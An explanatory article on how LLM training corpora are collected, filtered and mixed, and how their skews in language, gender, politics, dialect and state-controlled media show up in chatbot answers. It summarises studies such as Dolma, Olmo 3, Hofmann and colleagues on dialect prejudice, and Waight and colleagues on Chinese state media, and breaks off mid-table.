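# Hidden Training Data in Large Language Models: How Biases and Thinly Supported Claims Reach Users as Fluent Answers

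## Training corpora and what users cannot see of them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It reads a passage as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the passage, and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models.

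The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out random. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text, the pretraining corpus, and at each position compares the model's prediction with the token that follows. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. It is about 0.7 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. The procedure does not check whether a passage is true. If a corpus contains a false claim 98 times and the correction twice, in the same context, the penalty is lowest when the model gives the false claim a probability of 98%.

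Pretraining produces a text predictor, which will continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, ratings of competing answers, and graded tasks.

The training corpus is not included in the finished product. A model that answers from memory uses only its weights, so there is no retrieved page for the user to check. With retrieval, the system searches the web or another collection when the user asks a question, and adds what it finds to the text the model reads before answering. The user can then open the retrieved pages and check them.

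### Which pages a crawler fetches

Companies that sell the leading models publish little about their corpora, so open projects give the clearest view of how a corpus is built. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes the sources of a corpus of about three trillion tokens published by the Allen Institute for AI: 2,479 billion tokens of web pages, 411 billion of computer code, 89 billion from Reddit, 70 billion from scientific papers, 6 billion from books and 4.3 billion from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The researchers followed the known practices of commercial developers where they could, but nobody outside a company can check how closely its corpus resembles this one.

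Most of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a small American non-profit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Common Crawl estimates that its data makes up 70–90% of the training tokens of nearly all large language models. It has an interest in this figure, but the figure fits at least one documented case. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that more than 80% of the tokens used to train GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl.

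The archive is a sample of the web, and Common Crawl's staff told Baack that people are wrong to call it a copy of the internet. Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.19 billion pages from 43.2 million hosts (roughly, websites). To choose pages, the organisation ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to each one. A domain's score is the sum of 1/d over all other domains, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other domain to the one being scored. A domain that links directly adds 1, and one that is two links away adds 1/2. The crawler visits higher-scoring domains more often and takes more pages from them.

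Common Crawl says that ordering hosts by centrality is good at avoiding spam, but it also reduces variety. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from Common Crawl's own foundation, Ostendorff (2026) simulated crawls and found that this ordering roughly halved the number of top-level domains (.com, .fr, .ke and so on) compared with random order. The well-linked sites it favors do not have better text, at least by the usual filters. Across some 5.7 million hosts in a real crawl, depth of coverage had almost no correlation with the share of a host's pages that passed a quality filter.

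The clearest skew is in language. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers. German has 5.7% of pages and 1.6% of speakers, Chinese 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic 0.7% and 4.1%. Baack learned that part of the English surplus arises because the crawler runs from the United States, and multilingual sites tend to serve US visitors the English version. Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, has a share of only 0.010%, which *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, attributes to the country's websites being mostly in English. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the crawler also misses much of social media because it cannot get past login pages.

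Website owners also shape the archive through a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, though the large AI companies and Common Crawl have generally respected these files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, read the files at 3,668 news outlets and found that 34.2% barred GPTBot, the crawler that collects training text for OpenAI. Among outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check scores high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it scores low. In FineWeb, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, the share of tokens from high-scoring outlets fell from 0.46% in a 2020 release to 0.26% in one from 2025. The comparison does not show how much of that fall came from blocking rather than other changes to the web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti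 found no decline in the educational quality of FineWeb's text as a whole.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified the English pages of state and public broadcasters in FineWeb. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025 (33% and 82% under older ratings of who controls each outlet). The final steep rise began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

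### What the filters remove

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail a family of open models trained on Dolma 3, the successor to the first Dolma corpus. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. They removed 84.6% of them using rules against spam, adult sites, very short pages, stray symbols and repetition, and a filter that kept only English.

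An English filter is a small classifier that scores how English a page looks. In the first version of the Dolma corpus, it removed 61.7% of the data by size. Most of what it removed was in other languages, but some was English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) took 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, identified who ran each site and from where, and ran the pages through ten filters used for well-known models. Every page had already passed one English test, but another common language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page tied to Eastern Asia as one tied to Northern Europe. Names of products, people and places outside the English-speaking world lowered a page's score, as did a paragraph of Chinese on an otherwise English page.

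To filter for quality, a developer chooses reference texts as examples of good writing, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages that score high. The choice of reference texts largely determines which pages are kept. Lucy and colleagues found that classifiers whose good examples were pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news and media sites and low scores to the pages of home inspectors and estate agents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. Individuals' pages survived more often than those of organisations, and a country's wealth made no significant difference. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mainly chatbot conversations and posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms, so a page that reads like a helpful answer was presumably more likely to be kept. Soldaini and colleagues concede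 in a footnote that "quality" is a poor name for what these filters select, since their criteria are "inherently ideological".

Other filters target hate speech and pornography. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four of them over English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual terms caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs caught a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people, so the effect depends on the list. Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, but this figure is only a rough guide because the researchers deliberately picked many cases on which the systems disagreed. For queer slang in Dolma, *SLAyiNG*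 (2025) points to the quality filter instead, because a term's quality score predicted how badly the trained model handled it and its toxicity score did not.

### Copies, proportions and synthetic text

Of the 38.7 billion web documents that passed Olmo 3's filters, 67% were exact copies of others. Removing those, then near-copies, then repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. Without this step, a syndicated article would count once for every site that carried it. But the step also removes some evidence of quality, because the number of copies is, as Ettinger and colleagues note, a weak sign of it. They then chose which pages to repeat. In their worked example, the best-scoring 5% of pages on a topic appear seven times in training and the worst 40% do not appear at all. The developer therefore partly decides how often a text appears in training.

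The Olmo team chose the proportions of its training mix by training many tiny models on different mixtures, scoring them on benchmark tasks, and solving for the mixture with the best predicted scores. This increased the shares of science, mathematics and software. If none of the tasks tests a subject, such a procedure increases its share only by accident.

| Source in Dolma 3 | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of mix | Used ÷ available |
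|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

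The web pages in the final mix come from 3.15 billion documents, a little over 1% of those the team started with.

After this main run, Olmo 3 went through a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, which its makers call midtraining. About 57% of those tokens came from sources labelled synthetic, meaning text that other models largely wrote or rewrote. For one set, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. A claim in one of these questions may come from an anonymous commenter, but a model wrote the question, which makes the claim's origin one step harder to trace.

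Commercial developers add text that outsiders cannot collect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list newspapers, among them the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, that allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but block its rivals' crawlers. They also describe how a site's text can enter training data even when the site blocks a company's training crawler. The site may still allow the crawler that fetches pages to answer users' questions, and the company may then train on those conversations.

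### What a user cannot see

Three separate things stay hidden from the person reading an answer, and curing one leaves the other two in place.

Soldaini and colleagues found in 2024 that the makers of proprietary models revealed little or nothing about their training data, sometimes not even its size. California and the European Union now require a summary. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that categories this broad do not tell a copyright holder whether a particular work is included. The leading companies also run their own crawlers but do not publish the rules those crawlers follow. Outsiders therefore have to infer even basic facts, such as the mix of languages. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated that mix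 by having models generate 100,000 sequences each and counting the languages, on the assumption that output resembles training data, and found that English dominated.

Even if a developer published all its training data, users could not trace every answer to its sources. Dolma is a public corpus, but Soldaini and colleagues say it is too large to inspect in full. The training procedure is a greater obstacle, because each batch of text makes a small change to the same weights, and the finished model keeps only the sum of those changes. When a model reproduces a passage word for word, which researchers call memorisation, a search of an open corpus can find the match. When the wording is new, researchers have to estimate which documents caused the answer and by how much, a task known as data attribution.

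Even if a developer could trace an answer perfectly to its training data, the trace would not help a user who never sees it. When a model answers from memory, the user normally sees plain sentences with no source and no sign of how much training text supports each claim. That support varies enormously. The largest Olmo 3 model scores 86.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, and 30.9% on PopQA, a set of short open questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so the gap between the scores overstates the difference in knowledge, but the difference is still large.

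Suppose a user asks a chatbot two questions with retrieval switched off: when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and when a certain Welsh village chapel acquired its organ. The chatbot answers 24 November 1859 and 12 May 1887. The first date appears on many pages of any large English corpus, in many wordings. The second may appear on a single page of local history, if the filters let that page through, or on none. It could be right, or it could be a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false. The model could have declined to answer (abstention) or expressed doubt that matched its real chance of error (calibration). It did neither, so the user has two full dates, given in the same tone and without a source.

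## How frequencies in a corpus become associations and biases

The average of the −log p penalties over a whole corpus is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, wₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences that begin "the nurse said that", of which 850 continue with "she" and 150 with "he". If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, the average penalty for the next word is −0.85 log q − 0.15 log(1 − q). The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.85/q = 0.15/(1 − q), or q = 0.85. It is 0.42 there, compared with 0.69 if the model gives each word 50% and 0.70 if it gives "she" 99%.

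The result holds for any number of possible next tokens. If f denotes the frequencies in the text and q the model's probabilities, the average penalty −Σ f log q equals −Σ f log f + Σ f log(f/q). Training cannot change the first term, which depends only on the text. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals f.

Real models only approach this minimum, because most long contexts occur once and the model uses the same weights for every context. An adjustment made for "the nurse said that" also shifts the prediction after "a nurse on the night ward replied that". The model therefore learns a general association between nurses and female words, and applies it to sentences that appear nowhere in the corpus. It also learns to use other clues, so it will probably predict "he" for a nurse with a beard. The 85% matters most when nothing else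 in the passage indicates the nurse's gender.

### How decoding enlarges a skew

Decoding is the step that picks a word using the model's probabilities. If a system drew words at random according to those probabilities, its answers would have the same 85–15 split as the corpus. Many systems favor the likelier words more strongly. Temperature, a common control, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a T below 1 makes the most likely word even more likely. Top-p sampling, another common control, keeps only the smallest group of most likely words whose combined probability reaches a set threshold.

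| Decoding rule | Share of answers with "she" |
|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 1 | 85% |
| Random draw, temperature 0.7 | 92% |
| Random draw, temperature 0.5 | 97% |
| Top-p sampling, threshold 0.8 | 100% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% |

Under the last rule, a split of 51 to 49 would also become 100 to 0. Each "she" is a defensible guess on its own, and the distortion appears only across many answers, so a user who reads just one can't notice it. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a similar finding by Zhao and colleagues (2017), in which models that label objects and actions in pictures showed more gender bias than their training datasets.

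### Stereotypes in word vectors

Well before today's chatbots, researchers showed that word frequencies carry stereotypes. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) applied a version of the Implicit Association Test to existing vectors built from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. In the human test, people sort words into paired categories, and they are faster when a pairing fits their associations, such as flowers with pleasant words.

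The researchers replaced reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors. The cosine is higher when the words are used in more similar ways. A word's score is its average cosine with one set of attribute words minus its average cosine with another. The effect size, which cannot exceed 2, is the difference between the average scores of two groups of words, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores.

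| Association tested | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
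| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns agree in direction, but their sizes are not comparable, because the human figures reflect variation between people and the others reflect variation between words. Vectors built from Google News with a different algorithm also gave significant effects in every test, so the result does not depend on one corpus.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also scored 50 occupation words by how much closer they lay to female words than to male ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in American labor statistics. The method had therefore recovered a fact about jobs as well as a prejudice about names. In a Princeton CITP blog post about the work, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan wrote that algorithms have no good way of telling prejudices, facts and harmless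 associations apart. A reader of the post, Harald Korneliussen, added that a text complaining about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it, since it puts the words side by side. Unlike an embedding, a language model conditions on the whole passage, so it can learn that complaints about a stereotype continue differently from statements of it.

### Political slant

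The vectors show that bias in a corpus is correlated with bias in a system. Showing that one causes the other requires changing the corpus and holding everything else fixed. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued the pretraining of each on six collections of similar size, with left, center and right collections from news sites and another three from Reddit. They then had the models respond to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places respondents on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

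The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after it trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64, and neither more text nor more passes over it pushed the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues had removed hateful posts beforehand, so the shifts came from ordinary partisan writing.

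The slant also affected hate speech detection. The researchers trained several versions of RoBERTa for this task on identical examples. The version previously trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people and 87.8 on hate speech against Christians, while the version trained on right-leaning news scored 88.8 and 89.6. The differences are only one or two points, but they correspond to the slant of the news each version was trained on.

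The most detailed evidence for current models comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They drew random samples of English documents from the datasets behind three open model families, leaving out code and mathematics, and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They used another model to classify whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter immigration rules. They then had the trained models respond to 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. The last column below gives the correlation, across the eight policies, between the positions in the data and those in the model's responses.

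| Training data | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Example conversations (post-training) | Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
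| Ranked pairs of answers (post-training) | Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The left-leaning share may be an undercount, because the classifier identified 59% of the news articles that experts had rated left-leaning, compared with 75% of those rated right-leaning.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each rests on eight data points and the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model would therefore match another model's corpus almost as closely as its own. The figures show that models lean the same way as web text, but not that Falcon 2's leanings come from RefinedWeb in particular. Ceron and colleagues also say that the link does not prove causation.

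*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined C4, a filtered Common Crawl collection that Google used for its T5 model. A language model rated documents on 15 contested topics while playing people of different political views. Text on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion leaned clearly left, and text on economic topics was fairly balanced. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that C4 leaned left on 73% of the topics and supported the proposition on 80%. The stances of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, correlated with C4's at 0.56, and those of Google's Gemma 3 at 0.40, which was not statistically significant.

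OwnYourAI also reports that Gemma's stance pointed the same way as C4's on 80% of topics, but this doesn't show close agreement, because a model that endorsed every proposition would also have scored 80%. Meta and Google have not published the corpora of these two models either, so the comparison tests how closely the models resemble web text in general. The study also fine-tuned models to see how their behavior changed, which is closer to Feng and colleagues' method and better suited to testing cause.

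### Open stereotypes and covert ones

Post-training can remove a bias from the answers people check but leave it in others. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects without being told who the speakers are. The researchers used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. In one pair, the first tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up" and the second starts "I am so happy". They put each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives.

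When GPT-4 was asked explicitly about African Americans, its top adjectives were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. For the writers of tweets in African American English, its top adjectives were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. Across the 12 model versions tested, these covert associations were closest to the stereotypes that white American students reported in 1933, but were even more negative. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard spelling cannot explain it.

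The associations carried over into the models' decisions. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports a mock trial in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

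Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human ratings, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did, to see what post-training contributed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the open stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference well within chance. They describe this as training that conceals racism. A simpler explanation fits the results equally well. Raters may have seen and penalized open slurs but never been shown dialect pairs, so the training gave the model no reason to change its covert associations. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the ratings.

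If the plainer reading is right, post-training should be able to reduce a covert bias once developers measure it. There is some evidence of this for political bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) grades a model's response on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing reference text. According to the abstract reproduced on the website OpenTrain, training models to be consistent in sentiment and helpfulness substantially reduced covert political bias, including on tests not used in training.

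Newer research still finds dialect bias, but its measured strength depends on the test. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the same kind of tweet pairs on a graded scale, either one tweet at a time or both together. The bias was stronger when the model saw both. An audit that scores texts one at a time could therefore miss bias that appears when an employer uses the model to rank applicants against each other.

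### What else could explain a slanted answer

A slant can come from decoding, the wording of the question or post-training as well as from the corpus, and a skewed answer may simply be accurate.

Of these, decoding is the easiest to rule out, because a researcher can skip it and read the probabilities directly. Hofmann and colleagues did this, as does *Polar* (2026), a test of political bias that compares the likelihood a model gives to each answer option. Ceron and colleagues sampled every question 30 times at temperature 1, which roughly estimates the same probabilities. All three studies still found leanings. Decoding can turn a mild preference into a uniform answer, but only if the model already has that preference.

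The wording of a test can affect which political leaning a model appears to have. Feng and colleagues concede that critics find the political compass test vaguely worded and biased toward libertarian answers, and a model's reaction to one odd sentence is weak evidence of its leaning. Later studies average over many versions of each statement. Ceron and colleagues used 72 forms, including negated and reversed ones, so that any habit of agreeing would cancel out. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven models in 14 languages with 11 paraphrases of each statement and found that larger models leaned further toward the libertarian left, with large differences between languages. A leaning that persists across so many versions is not an accident of phrasing, though its size still depends on the language and the questions. All 38 models tested in *Polar* leaned left on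 American issues, but their results on South Korean issues were mixed and nearer the center, and translating the questions changed the scores.

Researchers can test the effect of post-training by comparing a model before and after it. The Olmo 3 base model, which has had no post-training, already leaned in the same direction as the finished versions on the eight policies. Its signal was weaker, partly because base models answer questionnaires erratically. The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining corpus, but that text was more one-sided, and on five of the eight policies the example conversations took a significantly stronger stance. So this model already had its lean after pretraining, and later training probably strengthened it. No other model family in the study had open data for every stage. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on most commercial chatbots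 because the base versions are unavailable.

The last explanation, that the skew reflects the world, has to be checked against outside data, such as labor statistics for occupations. If 85% of nurses are women, a model that gives a nurse a 0.85 probability of being a woman is well calibrated, and the only error is in decoding, which makes every nurse a woman. The explanation fails for dialect, because a defendant's grammar is not evidence of guilt and the paired tweets have the same meaning. No statistic can settle a question such as how large the welfare state should be. Researchers can compare a model with opinion surveys, but whether it should match them, and in which country, is a political choice.

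A cleaner experiment would train two models from scratch on corpora that differ in a single skew, give both the same post-training, and compare their probabilities at each stage. That is very expensive at commercial scale. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes very small models as a cheap substitute for testing ways to reduce bias during pretraining. It also found that sentences about social groups in the BabyLM corpus, a collection chosen to suit children, were mostly more negative than those in the training corpus of BERT, an early Google model. This is a reason to run small-model tests instead of trusting a corpus by its description.

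### Bias from missing text

A corpus can also bias a model through what it lacks. The loss adds up the penalties over all contexts, so a context that occurs 1,000 times counts 1,000 times, and one that never occurs does not count at all. The model still produces probabilities for a missing context, based on contexts it represents similarly. If a user asks about wedding customs in a district that no page describes, the model will tend to give the customs of better-documented places. The answer can be skewed even if no document in the corpus is prejudiced or false. Errors about rarely mentioned facts have a related cause.

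An auditor can find hostile or one-sided text by searching the corpus and counting, but finding bias from missing text requires an independent list of what ought to be there, such as a census, a register of languages or a directory of newspapers. A count of slurs, for example, would not reveal the imbalances that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes in the English part of C4, which leans heavily toward Wikipedia, patents and American news and consists mostly of documents from after 2011.

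A remedy for one kind can worsen the other. Deleting pages that contain sexual terms removes some hostile text about transgender people, but the filter tests described earlier showed that it also removes a disproportionate share of all sentences that mention them. Feng and colleagues warn that filtering out political slant risks censorship and could exclude people from political participation. Filters can also miss parody that contains no blocked words. Hofmann and colleagues point to "Mock Ebonics", text that parodies African American English, as one way that stereotypes about its speakers enter web corpora.

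In political text, the two kinds overlap. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents focused on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones focused on taxation, gun laws and Christianity. So even when the overall ratio between the two sides is 1.77 to 1, nearly all the text on some topics can come from one side. News about a whole country can also become one-sided when independent newspapers block crawlers and state broadcasters allow them.

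## State-controlled media traced from newspapers to chatbot answers

A government that controls what its newspapers print also controls much of the text that a crawler can collect in the country's language. To show that this changes chatbots' answers, researchers have to trace the text from the newspapers into the corpus, through training and into the answers. Most research on bias covers only one or two of these stages. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces the whole path for China in five studies and tests 37 other countries in a sixth.

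The researchers start from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed between 2012 and 2022. Earlier research had linked these articles to central government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the official doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

### From newspapers into the corpus

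The researchers compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. They scored each pair of documents by the overlap in their five-word sequences, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical), and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among those scoring just above 0.2, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

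About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention China's leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Among documents about soccer or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's and one for reading novels. Most matched documents contain only stretches of official text, so Waight and colleagues think the matches come mainly from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet, and less from sites reprinting whole scripts. The 12.2% is probably too low, because no list of official sites is complete. Even so, a developer who blocked every state outlet it knew of would probably leave most of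 this text in the corpus.

Li and colleagues compiled a dataset of state media from 136 countries and identified pages by web address instead of wording. They found that state media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. The two studies used different corpora and different definitions of state media, but a lower count would be expected if much official text appears on other sites.

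One widely repeated figure is too high. Princeton SPIA (2026), the public affairs school where one of the researchers works, announced that state-scripted news was 41 times as common in the training data as Chinese Wikipedia entries. That ratio compares news documents identified by their wording with documents hosted on Wikipedia's own site, so it leaves out copies of Wikipedia elsewhere. When the researchers identified Wikipedia's text by its wording too, the ratio fell to about 12.

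### Traces in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could complete official phrases from memory. They picked the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other web text, and another 1,000 typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of single-character edits needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

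The five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. One model perfectly completed a phrase that strings together the party slogans "four consciousnesses", "four confidences" and "two upholds". With a threshold of 20% instead of 40%, the rate fell by about half.

Official prose is formulaic, so a model might correctly complete an official phrase that wasn't in its training data. To check this, the researchers looked up how each opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents. Many of the web phrases are copyright notices and disclaimers, and 44% of the web phrases had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the official ones. The official phrases were therefore, if anything, harder to guess, so they were very probably in the models' training data. The test can't show which sources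 they came from, or whether they affected the models' other answers.

### An experiment on cause

To test for an effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had read very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of text:

- scripted newspaper articles;
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
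- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without any that overlapped noticeably with state-coordinated articles.

They then fine-tuned every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to China than the answer from a copy with no extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, the answers from the copy trained on it would be judged more favorable about half the time.

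After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, at most 3.3 million tokens, the copy gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. All three sets of text made the answers more favorable, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original copy and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both said that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted examples said that China is a democratic country. Other answers fit this pattern less well. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the copy trained on ordinary web pages said that they are, and added that China has a multi-party system.

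The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. English showed a smaller effect. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 gave similar results. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, so post-training in a language may weaken what a model learned from that language's press.

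The experiment exaggerates normal conditions in one respect, because the articles came last in the model's training, and text used late in training tends to have more influence. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are scattered among trillions of other tokens. The experiment therefore shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and shift them further than other news from the same press, but it doesn't estimate the size of the shift in ChatGPT or Claude.

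### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from these articles, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues registered a plan to test this before collecting the ratings. They asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that raters saw each pair in one language and could not tell which answer came from the Chinese question. Nine research assistants picked the answer more favorable to the leader, institution or country. They picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other subjects.

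The researchers used models as judges in a larger test of 828 questions on six countries. The judges rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favorable to China in 68.8% of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Within each company's pair, the more capable model had the larger gap. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the results for the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

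The gap also appeared with questions from real people, including 822 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat open with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those requests ask the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, so users may pass on slanted phrases under their own names.

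### Thirty-seven countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one country's media would dominate the text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly rating by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favorable to the government and its institutions than answers in English. In countries with the most press freedom, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favorable.

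The researchers expect the influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a great deal, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. Li and colleagues' counts show how large a share state media can have in such languages:

| Language | State media's share of web pages in FineWeb-2 | Share of those pages from outlets under government control |
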